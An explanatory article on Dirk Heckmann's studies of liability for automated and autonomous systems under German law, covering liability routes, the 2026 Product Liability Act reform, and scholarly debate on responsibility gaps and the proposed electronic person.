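# Dirk Heckmann on legal responsibility and liability for autonomous AI systems

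## Heckmann's studies and the legal concepts they use

Dirk Heckmann (born 1960) is a German professor of law at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Heckmann specializes in the law of digital technology, above all data protection, IT security and digital government. Part of this work deals with liability, meaning who must pay when a machine that runs with little or no human control injures a person or damages property. TUM's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Dirk Heckmann*, lists a chair in public law, security law and internet law at the University of Passau from 1996 to 2019 and, since 2003, a part-time seat on the Bavarian Constitutional Court. Heckmann has held the Munich chair, for law and security in digital transformation, since October 2019. According to *Top engagement*, TUM's announcement of the appointment, Heckmann also sat on the transport ministry's ethics commission on automated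 and connected driving and joined the federal government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018. Heckmann is also on the board of bidt, a Bavarian research institute, whose page *Prof. Dr. Dirk Heckmann* lists talks on AI agents, including one about how far companies may delegate tasks to them.

### The texts and their client

Heckmann's main treatment of liability is a study for the Vereinigung der Bayerischen Wirtschaft (vbw), the Bavarian business association. *Datenschutz, IT-Sicherheit und Haftung bei automatisierten Systemen* ("data protection, IT security and liability in automated systems") was published in July 2017 and revised in September 2021. The 2017 title page credits the Passau chair, and the imprint names Heckmann and Alexander Schmid, who also worked at the chair, as authors. The 2021 edition has only Heckmann on the title page and mentions Schmid for the earlier edition. Long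 passages are identical in both editions, so the changes in wording are worth noting.

A shorter companion piece, *Rechtliche Aspekte automatisierter Systeme* (Heckmann and Schmid, 2017), covers IT security and data protection for computer scientists but leaves out the liability rules. Some other texts are linked to Heckmann but are not Heckmann's own. The Data Ethics Commission's report of October 2019 and the final report of the commission on automated driving are joint works, although Heckmann notes in the 2021 study having played a major part in the latter. David Essers's thesis *Haftungsfragen automatisierter Systeme* (2024) appeared in a book series that Heckmann edits, but its finding that existing German liability law can often accommodate the conflicting interests is Essers's view.

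The vbw, which commissioned the study, represents companies that build and use automated systems, and stricter liability would cost those companies money. This hardly affects the study's account of the statutes, which anyone can check against the text of the law, but it does affect the emphasis. Heckmann addresses his advice to firms that buy and run machines, and the injured passer-by appears mainly as someone who might sue those firms.

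The forewords, both by Bertram Brossardt of the vbw, should be read with more caution because they go further than the chapters that follow. In 2021 Brossardt warned that the European legislature was about to overshoot with its rules on AI. In his closing chapter, Heckmann calls a final verdict on the draft AI Act premature, welcomes its risk-based approach and agrees with critics who faulted the draft for leaving out liability altogether.

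Heckmann specializes in public law, while liability between citizens and companies is mostly a matter of private law. His liability chapter is an expressly non-exhaustive overview and relies on specialists for contested points.

### What the scale of automation measures

In the 2021 study, automation means the transfer of individual tasks from people to artificial systems such as industrial robots. Autonomy is its highest form. An artificial intelligence (or an algorithm, where a simple series of commands is enough) takes over control completely, and a human never has to steer. In an autonomous car, everyone on board is a passenger. Heckmann distinguishes autonomy from the networked "smart factory", where many automated machines exchange data. Networking links machines side by side and is not a level above autonomy.

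Heckmann uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the automation of intelligent behaviour, for instance when a system extracts useful information from raw sensor data and draws conclusions that change what the program does next. A search engine qualifies if it analyses how people search, ranks its suggestions and recognises patterns, but not if it only retrieves catalogued entries. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns, by observation or trial and error, which action will best suit a given situation in future.

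To grade systems, Heckmann takes the five levels already in use for cars and rewrites them so that they fit any task.

| Level | What the system can do | What people still have to do | Heckmann's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Part of a task | Steer and guide throughout | An exoskeleton for lifting and carrying, or for people with paraplegia |
| 2. Partly automated | The whole task in specific situations | Watch constantly and step in at once if necessary | A conveyor belt, perhaps with automatic speed control, that cannot detect its own errors |
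| 3. Highly automated | The same, and it recognises its own limits and goes into a safe waiting state | Step in soon after a problem arises, without constant watching | An advanced industrial robot with many sensors that stops when a danger is unclear |
| 4. Fully automated | The same, and it solves problems itself within its performance limits | Nothing within those limits | A production system that spots a defective or slipped item and removes or rearranges it |
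| 5. Autonomous | The whole task in all situations | Nothing | A complex plant that detects and corrects every abnormal state |

People are freer to look away at each successive level. From level three they no longer have to watch constantly, and from level four they no longer have to step in, so long as the machine stays within its limits. Level five removes those limits. The factory example given for level five doesn't help much, since it only restates the definition. In the scale for cars, each level covers both how much the system can control, which is the technical side, and how much the driver may hand over, which is the legal side.

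The scale is useful for liability because of its legal side. If a level-two machine hurts someone while its supervisor is reading a newspaper, the supervisor is the obvious person to accuse of carelessness. At level five nobody had to watch, so anyone who alleges carelessness has to find it elsewhere, perhaps in the installation or maintenance. A newer model for cars, which Heckmann mentions in a footnote, reflects the same difference in its labels, which range from driver assistance at the bottom of the scale to "operator-based" automation at the top.

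The scale does not measure learning, though. Heckmann writes that AI is possible at every level, and that only the need for more advanced forms of it grows as automation increases. An exoskeleton that uses machine learning to adjust its support to the wearer's gait would be at level one, although no engineer fixed each of its movements in advance. A production line with a thorough set of fixed rules could reach level four without learning anything. Such a system could even reach level five under the 2021 definition, which allows a plain algorithm to count as autonomous, whereas the 2017 vbw study had tied autonomy to artificial intelligence.

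A court can therefore use the level to determine who should have been watching, but not what the manufacturer could have foreseen. Foreseeability may well be the harder question with a self-learning system, whose behaviour changes with data or experience. Heckmann discusses learning separately, in the liability chapter, as one possible source of error. In the 2017 edition, Heckmann and Schmid called the given programming the outermost limit of a system's freedom to learn. In the 2021 edition, Heckmann replaced that sentence with a discussion of "black-box effects", meaning unwanted behaviour that a system has taught itself and that even its developers cannot explain.

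### Four routes to compensation

German law has no single rule for harm done by machines. An injured person needs a legal basis for the claim, and those Heckmann discusses fall into four groups: contract, fault liability, strict liability and product liability. The injured person can often rely on more than one.

A contract claim is open to someone who has an agreement with the party that caused the loss. A company that has bought a robot can claim against the seller or the maintenance firm if that party broke a contractual duty, intentionally or carelessly. The seller or firm is also liable for the people it uses to carry out the contract. The buyer has to prove the breach and the loss. Fault is less of an obstacle than in other claims, because section 280 of the Civil Code generally requires the party in breach to show that it was not at fault. The two sides can limit liability in advance,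 though not for intentional harm.

Heckmann describes combined contracts for buying and maintaining robots, under which the supplier must also provide regular updates. Under consumer rules in force since 2022, sellers of goods with digital elements must provide such updates and are liable for faulty ones. In 2021, it was still unclear exactly when a robot falls short of what the contract promised, because there was no settled case law.

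**Fault liability (Verschuldenshaftung).** Section 823(1) of the Civil Code is the basic rule when the injured person has no contract with anyone involved, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling delivery drone. Anyone who suffers unlawful injury to life, body, health, property or a comparable right has a claim against whoever caused it intentionally or carelessly. That may be the employee who operated the machine wrongly, the firm that skipped its maintenance, or the manufacturer. The claim fails unless the claimant proves the injury, its cause and the fault.

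In some situations the legislature has reversed the burden of proving fault. When a car injures someone, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The EU's data protection regulation works similarly for companies that mishandle personal data. These are still cases of fault liability, because defendants who prove they were not at fault pay nothing.

**Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung)** does not depend on fault. Heckmann gives the usual justification that some activities are dangerous but useful enough for the law to permit them, and whoever creates such a danger should pay for the resulting harm. The keeper (Halter) of a car does nothing unlawful by having it, but must compensate people it injures in operation. A claimant need only show the damage and its connection with the vehicle's operation. Much the same applies to the keeper of an aircraft,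 including a commercial drone, and both keepers must carry insurance.

Strict liability exists only where a statute creates it, and German law has no such statute for robots in general. If a care robot injures a patient, the nursing service's choice to use a robot is therefore not enough on its own to give the patient a claim against the service.

**Product liability (Produkthaftung).** Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, which both editions of the study apply, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Act covers property damage only to things in private use, and not to the defective product itself, so a factory owner whose robot wrecks the machine next to it has to rely on contract or fault liability. The Act also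 caps compensation, but fault liability can apply to damage above the cap.

Heckmann classifies product liability as a form of strict liability, since neither depends on fault. Distinguishing the two is useful for automated systems, because the keeper of a car can be liable even if the car worked properly, while the manufacturer is liable only for a defect, which is hard for an outsider to prove in complex software.

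The Bundestag passed a new Act in October 2026 that will soon replace the 1989 Act, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). According to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation on the bill by the German medical technology association BVMed, the 1989 Act still governs products marketed up to 8 December 2026, and the new Act, which expressly covers software and AI systems, applies from 9 December.

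### "Nachdenken, selten aber Umdenken"

Heckmann opens the 2021 study by arguing that automated systems call for "Nachdenken, selten aber Umdenken" (reflection, but seldom rethinking). In Heckmann's view, automation has long been part of industry, and its spread into daily life is a gradual development that the law should not try to stop. The law should weigh the interests that the technology affects and channel developments that could become dangerous. Heckmann concludes that most of the new legal questions can already be answered under existing rules.

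One question in the introduction is whether liability will move from the person who directly caused the harm to whoever programmed the machine. Another is whether the law might need a new category, the e-person. In the final chapter, Heckmann sees a remaining need for new or updated rules on automation and cites the 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving as a case where the legislature had already responded.

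Heckmann's practical advice is more cautious than the slogan. Although statutory claims exist, he mainly advises companies to think through the main dangers beforehand and then agree by contract with manufacturers and service providers on what care each side owes, what properties the product must have and who is responsible for what. This is sensible between two firms with lawyers, and it may spare them a dispute over rules that no court has yet applied to such machines. But it does little for a pedestrian hit by the drone, who is not a party to the contract. For that person, the thesis holds only if existing rules on fault liability, strict liability and product liability require someone to pay.

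## Liability of manufacturers and operators

Whether any of those rules helps the pedestrian depends first on what went wrong with the machine. Heckmann therefore begins the liability chapter of the 2021 study by listing the possible errors, the people they can hurt and the people who might have to pay. He then turns to the legal claims.

### Errors, victims and defendants

Many errors are ordinary technical faults. A sensor fails or measures inaccurately, or the software misreads data that the sensor collected correctly. A machine can also do harm when its hardware and software run as intended, because the developers specified the wrong behaviour. Attackers can take over a working machine ("hijacking"). The firm that uses a machine can install it badly, skip maintenance, run outdated firmware or enter wrong data, and an employee can use it beyond what it was built to do.

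Responsibility is harder to assign for behaviour that a system has taught itself. Heckmann accepts that often nobody can predict such behaviour in a particular case, but adds that a manufacturer will generally know that its technology can behave atypically. In Heckmann's view, responsibility can therefore always attach to the conduct of developers, users or both. Someone may have fed the system the wrong data, given it poor feedback or used it for a purpose it was not meant for. It is sensible to look for such mistakes, but there may be none. A developer can choose good data, test carefully and still sell a robot that later learns dangerous behaviour, and knowing in general that this can happen does not by itself amount to carelessness. The dispute over responsibility gaps is largely about this kind of case.

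The people most at risk are those closest to the machine, such as the worker beside an industrial robot or the patient and nurse beside a care robot. The firm that uses the machine can also suffer losses when a fault wrecks other equipment and the resulting backlog leads to cancelled orders or claims from customers. Bystanders are also at risk once machines leave the premises. Heckmann gives the example of an industrial drone that has to cross public land, where it can crash into passers-by or unlawfully record them.

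Possible defendants include the manufacturer and developer, suppliers of firmware or components, dealers, the firm using the machine, the employee in charge of it, the private owner and the hacker. A telecoms company may also be liable if its network fails, mostly under its contract with the machine's operator, though such contracts usually allow some downtime without compensation. As a rule, the injured person sues whoever is responsible for the error. This is difficult for a pedestrian, who has to know what the error was to choose the right defendant, because the manufacturer or operator usually holds the data that would reveal it.

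### From contract to a duty owed to everyone

Under the consumer contract rules in force since 2022, a buyer whose smart device has faulty software can make a claim against the seller, even if another company wrote the software. Heckmann therefore expects the contract between seller and manufacturer to become more important, since the seller will want to recover its costs.

The two editions place the duty to monitor a product in different areas of law. In 2017, Heckmann and Schmid discussed it under contract. They argued that automated systems work in surroundings too complex for anyone to complete the design in advance, so someone has to observe them in use and keep improving them. In 2021, Heckmann moved the duty to fault liability under section 823(1), as part of a manufacturer's liability for carelessness, which German lawyers call Produzentenhaftung. The change matters because a duty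 under section 823 also protects bystanders, whereas a contractual duty to supply patches mainly protects the customer who paid for them.

According to the 2021 text, the "operator of the software" must respond if patches or updates can remove or reduce a danger. The phrase is not very precise, because the company that runs the update service may not be the one that built the machine. Heckmann notes that in networked factories it is becoming harder to say who counts as the manufacturer of a given part.

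A claim under section 823 is easier to prove against the manufacturer, a point Heckmann's overview leaves out. Since a 1968 judgment about a contaminated poultry vaccine, the Federal Court of Justice has required a manufacturer whose defective product caused an injury to show that it was not careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect and the causal link. A claimant suing a firm that only uses the machine normally has to prove carelessness as well.

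Section 823(2) offers a second way to sue for fault, when someone has broken a rule that protects individuals and not just the general public. Heckmann's examples include the Product Safety Act, which bans unsafe products from the market, and the rules on medical devices, air traffic and data protection. A passer-by whom a drone has unlawfully filmed can also claim directly under Article 82 of the EU's data protection regulation.

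### Driving errors as product defects

Heckmann expects automation to shift liability towards manufacturers. The manufacturer of a manually driven car is liable for flaws in its design or production, while the driver is responsible for driving errors. If the manufacturer determines how an automated car reacts, a driving error can be a product defect for which the manufacturer may be liable.

This argument assumes that the car's reactions are fixed when it leaves the factory. The passage is nearly the same in both editions, although by 2021 Heckmann was describing systems that learn behaviour no developer chose. If a car keeps learning after its sale, the claimant would have to argue that the defect was there from the start, either in how the car learns or in the lack of limits on what it can learn. A court might well accept that, but the study doesn't develop the point.

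Heckmann also fears that drivers will blame the car after every accident, even when they were steering. Since 2017 the Road Traffic Act has required automated cars to record whether the driver or the system was in control, and a 2021 rule requires keepers of autonomous vehicles to store certain data. Both rules apply only to road vehicles. In the outlook to the 2017 edition, Heckmann and Schmid wrote that the remaining problem was robot accidents that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and they called for technical means of recording what happened.

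In 2021, lawyers strongly disagreed about whether software alone was a "product" under the 1989 Act. Heckmann gives the question little weight, arguing in a footnote that automated systems always combine software and hardware. But the chapter's opening list of automated systems includes algorithmic systems for controlling and monitoring industrial plants, an item added in 2021. A factory can buy such a program on its own and run it on computers it already has. If the program then opens the wrong valve, the software maker's liability under the Act could depend on whether software alone is a product.

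### Keepers of cars and drones

Compulsory car insurance covers both the keeper's strict liability under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act and the driver's liability for presumed fault under section 18. Heckmann asks whether a driver in the usual sense still exists once the law allows the person behind the wheel to do something else. In an autonomous vehicle nobody drives, so only the keeper's liability remains. The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving provides for a "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres, but contains no special liability rule for that person. An injured person suing the supervisor has to prove negligence under section 823 of the Civil Code.

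Section 33 of the Air Traffic Act makes a drone's keeper strictly liable. Ordinary private liability insurance usually doesn't cover drones, so the keeper needs a separate policy. For both kinds of vehicle, Heckmann leaves open how the keeper and manufacturer should share the cost when most accidents originate in the firmware. The keeper must compensate the victim however that cost is shared.

### Illustration: one injury, three machines

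In a hypothetical case, a self-learning machine placed on the market before 9 December 2026 injures a pedestrian, whose treatment and lost earnings come to 20,000 euros. The machine had taught itself a manoeuvre that its developers cannot explain. In the first version, the machine is an autonomous car that swerves onto the pavement; in the second, a delivery drone that dives into the street; and in the third, a factory robot that throws a metal part out through an open gate.

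| Machine | Who owes the 20,000 euros | What the pedestrian has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Car | The keeper, with compulsory insurance behind the claim | The injury, the loss and their connection with the car's operation |
| Drone | The keeper, also with compulsory insurance | The injury, the loss and an accident in the drone's operation |
| Factory robot | The firm, if it was careless; the manufacturer, if the robot was defective; otherwise nobody | The injury and the loss, plus either the firm's carelessness or a defect in the robot, and that this caused the injury |

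If a car or drone harms a pedestrian in an unexplained manoeuvre, the keeper's insurer still compensates the pedestrian. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it bears the loss if it cannot prove a defect.

With the robot, the pedestrian has that problem instead. The pedestrian's best argument may be the open gate, since a court could find that a careful firm would have closed it or put up a barrier. If the gate had to be open and the firm kept up its maintenance, the claim against the firm probably fails. The claim against the manufacturer then depends on showing that a robot that behaves this way was defective when it was sold, which will probably take an expert and access to the robot's data. If that claim fails too, the pedestrian bears whatever part of the 20,000 euros health insurance and sick pay do not cover. The outcome differs only because no statute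 makes firms that run robots strictly liable.

### What a contract between firms can settle

Heckmann advises planning for accidents by contract. He specifically recommends that contracts between the maker of an AI system and the firm that uses it cover data, feedback and intended use. In the robot case, the factory and the manufacturer could agree who supplies the training data, who checks what the robot has learned, who installs updates, who keeps the logs, and who pays if nobody can explain an accident.

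The factory has good reason to follow this advice. If the robot damages the machine next to it, the factory can claim under section 823 only if the manufacturer was negligent. A good contract can also cover lost production and unexplained accidents.

Such a contract changes little for the pedestrian, who is not a party to it. Suppose the manufacturer agrees to bear the cost of all accidents. If the factory skipped its maintenance, the pedestrian can still sue the factory, which has to pay and then recover the money from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is insolvent by then, the factory bears the loss. The Product Liability Act also prevents the two firms from agreeing that the manufacturer owes the pedestrian nothing. Heckmann wants contracts to produce a "fair and appropriate" distribution of liability, and they can do so between the two firms. The pedestrian benefits only indirectly,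 if clear duties lead to better maintenance or if logs show what happened.

### The new Product Liability Act

The Act that the Bundestag passed in October implements the EU's product liability directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which the European Parliament and the Council adopted to replace the 1985 directive. The provisions described here come from the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The final wording may differ on some points because the legal affairs committee issued its own recommendation before the vote (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

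Heckmann's study listed three reforms under discussion in 2021: covering software, updating the concept of a defect and easing the burden of proof. It did not endorse any of them. The new law addresses all three reforms.

The new Act covers software however the manufacturer supplies it, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. This ends the dispute Heckmann set aside in a footnote. A program that opens the wrong valve in a factory is now covered even if the factory bought it separately.

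When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They normally assess the product as of the moment it came onto the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, however, they assess it as of the moment that control ends. The ability to supply updates counts as control. During that time, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose only after the sale if the cause was its software, an update or a missing security update. Under the new rules, a missing patch can make the manufacturer liable even if it was not careless, whereas liability under the monitoring duty that Heckmann described in 2021 required carelessness.

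The bill also covers hijacking. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account, and if a defect and an attacker together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.

Under the directive, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

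The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, objected that the bill's rules on the burden of proof went further than the directive requires. Heckmann's client, the business association vbw, lobbied for the most restrained implementation possible, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register (Lobbyregister), *Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (2026).

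The new rules would considerably improve the pedestrian's chances against the maker of the factory robot. The pedestrian could ask the court for the robot's logs, and throwing metal into the street may well count as an obvious malfunction. But the manufacturer is still not liable if the state of science and technology at the relevant time did not allow anyone to detect the defect. This defence may well decide cases involving self-taught behaviour, because the manufacturer will say that nobody could have foreseen the particular manoeuvre. The pedestrian's lawyer could reply with Heckmann's observation that manufacturers generally know their technology can produce atypical behaviour, and argue that the manufacturer therefore knew of the danger even if it could not foresee the manoeuvre. No court has yet ruled on this under the new Act. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a report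 for the technology site ifun.de, expects that judges will have to work out when software errors lead to compensation at all.

Victims of very large accidents benefit from the removal of the liability caps, one of the changes BVMed lists. Claimants also no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses (Januschewsky, 2026). If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer and, under certain conditions, a warehouse and shipping company, a supplier or an online marketplace.

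The Act changes little for firms that only use a robot. They are still liable only for carelessness, and the Act creates no strict liability for robot operators. However, anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. This could include a factory that creates a new danger by retraining its robot for a task the manufacturer never assessed.

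The old law will remain relevant for years. The cut-off on 9 December 2026 refers to the day a product comes onto the market, as PwC Deutschland explains in *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), meaning the day the individual item was first supplied in the EU. A robot delivered in November 2026 therefore stays under the 1989 Act, even if another factory buys it second-hand in 2028. Claims under that Act expire only ten years after the product came onto the market, so someone injured by that robot in 2035 will still have to prove the defect without the new presumptions.

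## Responsibility gaps and the proposal of an e-person

If a factory robot injures a pedestrian even though the firm was careful, and nobody can prove a defect, the pedestrian bears the loss. Some lawyers regard this as ordinary misfortune, while others call it a responsibility gap and want to close it. The most radical proposal is to make the machine itself liable.

### The argument, premise by premise

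The argument for a responsibility gap is that a robot cannot owe anyone compensation, because German law imposes duties on human beings and on legal persons such as companies, and a robot is neither. If people only have to pay for harm when they did something wrong, the victim gets nothing when everyone behind the machine took the care the law expects. This would be the case if the developers tested it properly, the operator maintained it, and the employee in charge used it as intended.

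Private law scholars Anna Beckers (Maastricht) and Gunther Teubner (Frankfurt) conclude in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024) that under current law, nobody is liable when autonomous software causes harm and the people involved did nothing wrong.

This goes too far as a description of German law. Keepers of cars and drones are liable even if they were not careless, and so are manufacturers of defective products. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of private law in Vienna, argues in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (2020), an article for the magazine Forschung & Lehre, that self-driving cars leave no gap because the keeper is liable anyway. The remaining question is whether it is fair for keepers to go on paying the insurance premiums when manufacturers will probably cause most of the accidents.

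The argument is stronger where no strict liability applies, as with the factory robot, or where the victim has lost only money. An investor who loses savings through trading software, for example, has suffered no injury or property damage. Neither the old nor the new Product Liability Act covers such a loss, and neither does section 823(1) of the Civil Code.

### Attribution, carelessness and proof

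The word "gap" covers three problems. One is that there may be no human act to which the law can attribute the harm. For example, a trading program may buy shares that its operator never chose. Teubner (2019) writes in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* that most German private lawyers treat the purchase as the operator's own declaration. He calls this an untenable fiction when even the programmer could not have predicted the purchase.

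A physical injury can usually be traced to a human act, because somebody built the machine and somebody switched it on, but possibly neither of them was careless. Negligence requires that a careful person could have foreseen the danger, and a self-learning system can do things that nobody foresaw. Wendehorst discusses a robot lawnmower that runs over a child's foot. She argues that nobody may use a dangerous machine with unpredictable behaviour near children's feet, so someone will usually be liable for that reason alone. This is convincing for a lawnmower, whose blades are an obvious danger, but less so for a machine that had worked harmlessly for years or one that a hospital uses because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. A court might well find that using such a machine was reasonable.

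Even when somebody was careless or the product was defective, the victim may be unable to prove it because the software is opaque or several companies contributed to it. Wendehorst suspects that the real gaps lie more in these problems of proof. The cause of damage is hard to find when devices are networked, and lawyers struggle to classify software updates. Wendehorst also mentions new kinds of harm, such as harm to privacy.

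Logs and presumptions help victims with proof, but not when the logs show that everyone was careful. In that case, the victim needs either a rule that makes someone pay regardless of fault or a compensation fund.

### What Heckmann answers and what he leaves open

In the introduction to the 2021 study, Heckmann asks whether liability will move back to the programming and whether the law needs an e-person. He asks this because a machine acting "independently" raises the question of attribution.

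In the liability chapter, Heckmann gives a cautious yes to the question about programming. He writes that a considerable shift towards manufacturers and developers could take place, and cites the tenth rule of the ethics commission on automated driving, in which the commission expects responsibility to move from drivers to the manufacturers and operators of the technology, among others. The keeper remains liable to the victim, so programming becomes an additional ground for liability.

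Heckmann does not accept that there is an attribution gap, because he holds that responsibility can always attach to what developers or users did. To establish negligence, he relies on manufacturers' general knowledge that their technology can behave atypically. He does not say who should pay if a court finds this general knowledge insufficient.

He recognises the problem of proof most clearly, stating that a claimant who cannot prove fault cannot enforce a claim based on fault.

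The study raises the question of the e-person but does not answer it. Neither the liability chapter nor the closing chapter returns to the idea, although Heckmann cites two documents that deal with it. He mentions the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017, which made the e-person widely known, but only for its call for a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. He cites the Data Ethics Commission's report, which rejects the e-person, in a passage about discriminatory algorithms.

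### The Parliament's electronic person

In its non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament made recommendations to the European Commission on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the Commission to examine several options, one of which was the e-person. The others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into such a fund. A public register was to show which fund covered each robot. In the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause.

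Making the robot an e-person would give victims a single defendant, so they would not need to find out whose mistake it was. But they would be compensated only if that defendant could pay. If the injured pedestrian has lost 20,000 euros and the robot has 5,000 euros in its fund, the pedestrian is 15,000 euros short unless the firm or the manufacturer is also liable. Insurance for the full amount would solve this, but the robot has no income of its own, so the firm or the manufacturer would have to pay the premiums, and they could do that just as well without making the robot a legal person.

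Wendehorst rejects the e-person partly for this reason. She argues that once a machine has its own assets, it would make more sense to think of it as a new type of company, an "e-GmbH" (a GmbH is a German limited company). She expects strict liability and compulsory insurance to achieve the desired results much more easily. She also thinks that treating machines like people, even in a few respects, would encourage ethically questionable confusion.

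A review of Meik Thöne's book *Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung* adds that users and manufacturers could evade responsibility by leaving the e-person to pay, which would give them less reason to prevent accidents. The reviewer also mentions the deodand, an old English rule under which the object that had caused the harm was forfeited. Strict liability combined with insurance replaced this rule in the nineteenth century.

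Some of the opposition is philosophical. In *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, a working paper from the research institute bidt, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin argue that responsibility requires some degree of reason, freedom and autonomy, which they do not expect even complex AI systems to reach soon. Heckmann sits on bidt's board, but the paper gives its authors' own view. Their argument about moral responsibility does not settle whether a machine could be a legal person like a company, which can owe money without having a mind.

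The Parliament itself gave up the idea within four years. In a resolution of October 2020 on liability for AI, it found legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, using or interfering with them. Heckmann cites the draft regulation attached to that resolution when he writes that responsibility lies with developers and users.

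### Limited legal capacity for software agents

Teubner thinks the responsibility gap is growing but does not want to give software agents full legal personhood either. An e-person would own assets and owe compensation itself. Under Teubner's proposal, a software agent needs no assets because its principal, the person or company it works for, pays for its mistakes. The agent has only enough legal capacity to act on the principal's behalf, for instance by concluding a contract in the principal's name.

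The model is the law on human helpers. Under section 278 of the Civil Code, a company that uses an employee to perform a contract is liable for the employee's fault as if the fault were its own. Wendehorst illustrates the problem with a bank that checks a customer's creditworthiness. If a clerk makes a careless mistake, the bank is liable even if it chose and supervised the clerk carefully. If software makes the mistake, the prevailing view is probably that the bank is not liable as long as it bought the program from a recognised supplier, followed the instructions and monitored the results.

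Teubner regards this as unequal treatment. A company should not escape liability by giving a clerk's job to a program, and customers will have to bear more losses as companies delegate more work in this way. In Teubner's view, section 278 can only apply to a helper with legal capacity, so the law has to grant the software some degree of legal capacity.

Only programs that act autonomously would qualify. For Teubner, a software agent acts autonomously if it has to choose between alternatives, weighs several criteria in choosing, and behaves in ways its programmer can correct but cannot predict or explain afterwards. It does not need consciousness or feelings. Teubner compares software agents to companies, which also count as actors because society treats them as such.

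Teubner wants the same approach outside contracts, and prefers it to new rules on strict liability. He argues that strict liability was designed for dangerous things such as cars, whereas the risk with a software agent is that it makes a wrong decision. Statutes on strict liability also usually exclude purely financial losses. Under Teubner's rule, the factory would have to pay the pedestrian if the robot's own behaviour was wrongful, even though no human was careless.

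### Auer's objections

Marietta Auer, another scholar of private law, published a reply the same day, *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (Auer 2019). She argues that limited legal capacity is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks Teubner describes. Product liability, for instance, applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form. Whether someone has to pay depends on the liability rule, not on the legal status of the thing that did the damage. Auer also argues that the fact that a system communicates does not imply that it should have rights. She adds that if artificial systems are to have legal capacity, she would rather give it to forests, ponds and mudflats.

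Auer also objects to the test for autonomy. A decision that nobody can predict is a technical risk, like those in construction planning and road traffic. Autonomy in private law is instead the ability to shape one's own affairs through law, for example by making binding contracts.

Another objection concerns incentives. Liability works because people want to avoid paying, and Auer doubts that the threat of having to reimburse its principal could make a program behave better. It would be simpler to program it correctly from the start. This is a serious problem for the e-person, which would be the only one to bear the sanction. It is a weaker objection to Teubner's proposal, because there the principal pays and can choose better software or use none. Similarly, an employer is liable for a clerk even if the clerk could never repay the money.

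Auer's most fundamental objection is that a victim going unpaid does not by itself show a gap in the law. Compensation is the exception in private law, and most losses stay with whoever suffers them, so anyone who wants to shift a loss has to give a reason. This is right, and it exposes a weakness in the simple form of the gap argument. But Teubner does give a reason, at least for contracts, namely that the customer would have been paid if a human being had made the same mistake. Auer rejects the comparison because a machine cannot respond to incentives, but this reasoning again leaves out the principal.

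Auer does not want to leave the law as it is. She expects the duty of care in programming and using such software to turn increasingly into objective rules on attribution, responsibility and the burden of proof. The presumptions in the new Product Liability Act are a step in that direction, although they help claimants only against manufacturers and others liable under the Act.

### Three cases of unpaid victims

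In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) insist that current law does leave victims without compensation, and they use three cases to show it. They do not mention Auer.

Beckers and Teubner discuss a lawsuit by a Hong Kong investor, Samathur Li, against the investment broker Costa. A computer called K1 searched online sources for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict the prices of American stock futures. It had done well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading, including more than 20 million dollars on a single day in February 2018. Li sued for 23 million. Beckers and Teubner argue that under current law Li gets nothing if Costa and everyone else involved fulfilled their duties. They would make Costa liable for K1's wrongful decisions as it would be for those of a human agent. They reject strict liability here because it would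 make the broker pay for every loss, including losses from proper trades.

Beckers and Teubner describe a partly invented case in which reporters and software sift through a huge leak of documents together and accuse an innocent person of tax offences. Nobody can tell whether the software or the reporters made the mistake. Beckers and Teubner would treat the group as a single actor. The victim could sue the company at its centre, usually the software's producer, which could then recover part of the money from the others according to how much each profited from and controlled the system.

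The remaining case is the American "flash crash" of 2010. A trader's fake orders helped set it off, but Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to trading programs that reinforced one another. They see no point in looking for a single culprit and propose a fund, financed by a fee on the users and producers of such programs. The fund would pay only if the programs had broken a rule, since ordinary price swings are part of the risk of investing.

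The cases also explain why Beckers and Teubner reject a general e-person. In the newsroom case, no individual actor can be identified, and in the crash case, a victim would have to find the responsible e-person among many. They think full personhood would make sense only if programs one day pursued their own economic interests. They propose limited legal capacity only for the K1 case.

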